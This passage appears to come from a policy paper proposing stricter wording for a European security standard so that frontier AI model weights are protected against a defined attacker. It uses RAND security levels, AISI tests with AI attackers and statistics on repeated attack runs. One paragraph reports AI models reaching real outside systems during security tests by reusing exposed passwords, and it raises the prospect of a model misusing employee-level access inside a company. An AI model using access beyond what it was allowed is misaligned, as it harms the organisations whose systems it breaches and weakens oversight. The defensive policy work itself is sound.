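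If open models stay four to ten months behind, each model will need this protection for less than a year. Even RAND's most urgent measures could take about a year to put in place. A company can't wait until a covered model appears to start building its defences, so the requirements should apply to the places where it trains and stores such models.

The requirements should name the attacker and describe its people, money, time, starting access and AI tools. RAND's OC3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders, is a realistic choice for now, with a published date for moving to OC4, which covers ordinary state operations. The description should assume that the attacker has the best AI models on the market or available for download, without safeguards.

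The company's own models belong in the description too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A model with an employee's level of access could in principle do the same inside the company.

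**Turn "should" into "shall" where the attacker makes it necessary.** Not every recommendation needs to change. These matter most for stopping a capable thief:

| Provision | In the baseline | At the frontier level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 | Should make sure suppliers follow the Code | Shall hold suppliers that can reach the weights to the frontier level |
| 3.1 | Should review the threat analysis regularly | Shall review it every six months, and after a marked change in attackers' abilities |
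| 3.1.3 | Weighs cost and the company's own risk tolerance | Shall also count harm to people outside the company |
| 6.1 | Shall evaluate access controls and identify measures | Shall apply them |
| 9.2.1 | Should use independent testers | Shall use them |
| 12.2 | Should analyse logs | Shall analyse them continuously, with someone able to respond at any hour |

The added level should include the measures that have no real counterpart in the baseline, above all limits on copies and on outgoing data, checks on staff, guarded buildings and trusted hardware. RAND's lists for SL3 are a reasonable starting point. As under the EU code, a company should be free to use a different measure if it can show that it works equally well. The EU code's requirement that companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it is also worth adopting.

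Tests should match the attacker's strength. AISI's design is a good model because it has a clear goal and no planted route to it. Its next version adds separate trials from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. A company should run such tests with its security staff on duty, as they would be in a real attack.

This kind of test is much easier to repeat with AI attackers than with human ones. Suppose a company runs an attacking model 59 times and every run fails. If the true chance of success per run were 5% or more, that would happen less than 5% of the time. At $168 a run, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, although failed runs might cost more because the model keeps trying until its budget is gone.

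That result wouldn't be enough by itself, because an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 unnoticed attempts. The company needs either a far lower success rate or a good chance of catching the attacker after the first few attempts, which is another reason to make log analysis compulsory. It also needs human testers, who can trick an employee or walk into a building.

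The description of the attacker should have a fixed review date. Even a year between reviews is long, given that AISI's easier network first fell in April and its hardest in November. Revising a European Standard that often would be slow, so it would be quicker to put the description in a separate technical specification, which does not need a ballot, and have the standard refer to the latest version.

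### A stricter version of 5.4.2

At the frontier level, 5.4.2 could read like this:

> (a) Developers shall protect every copy of a covered model's weights, including backups and compressed copies, so that the reference attacker cannot take more than 1% of the non-public data in them.
>
> (b) The reference attacker has ten experienced professionals, six months, $1 million, the help of one employee with access to the weights, and the most capable AI models that anyone can buy or download at the time, with their safeguards removed.
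>
> (c) Developers shall not weaken these protections because of cost or their own tolerance for risk.
>
> (d) At least once a year, and after any major change to the systems that hold the weights, an independent team with the means of the reference attacker shall try to take the weights. Developers shall correct the weaknesses the team uses and repeat the test.
>
> (e) Developers shall report a suspected theft within five days to the authority named in the contract or law that applies this level.

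Paragraph (a) replaces "proportionate" with a result an assessor can check. The 1% comes from RAND's suggested yearly limit on what researchers may take out at SL3. Because the 1% is measured against the non-public data, the paragraph also covers private products built on public models.

The figures in (b) are RAND's for OC3, apart from the AI models and the exact number of months. The reference to AI names no products, so it stays current as new ones go on sale between reviews. A state could still have better tools than anything on sale, but OC3 is not meant to cover states.

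Companies would probably resist paragraph (c) most, since it removes the freedom they have under 3.1.3. But (b) already limits the requirement to stopping an attacker with $1 million and one insider, which answers the fair objection that no security budget is unlimited. Beyond that, a company can decide for itself whether to spend more.

The two example companies from the guides would have different duties. The fraud-detection company adapted an open model, so the level would almost certainly not cover it, and the present 5.4.2 would still apply to it. The company that sells access to one of the best models in the world could no longer meet the provision with a threat model that leaves out the rival and the bribed employee.

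It is unclear whether any developer would pass today. Even the leading companies reportedly only just reach SL3, if at all, and the AI tools in (b) make this attacker stronger than the one RAND had in mind. Developers might well fail the first round of tests, so ETSI or a customer would need to give them time to fix the problems before requiring a pass.
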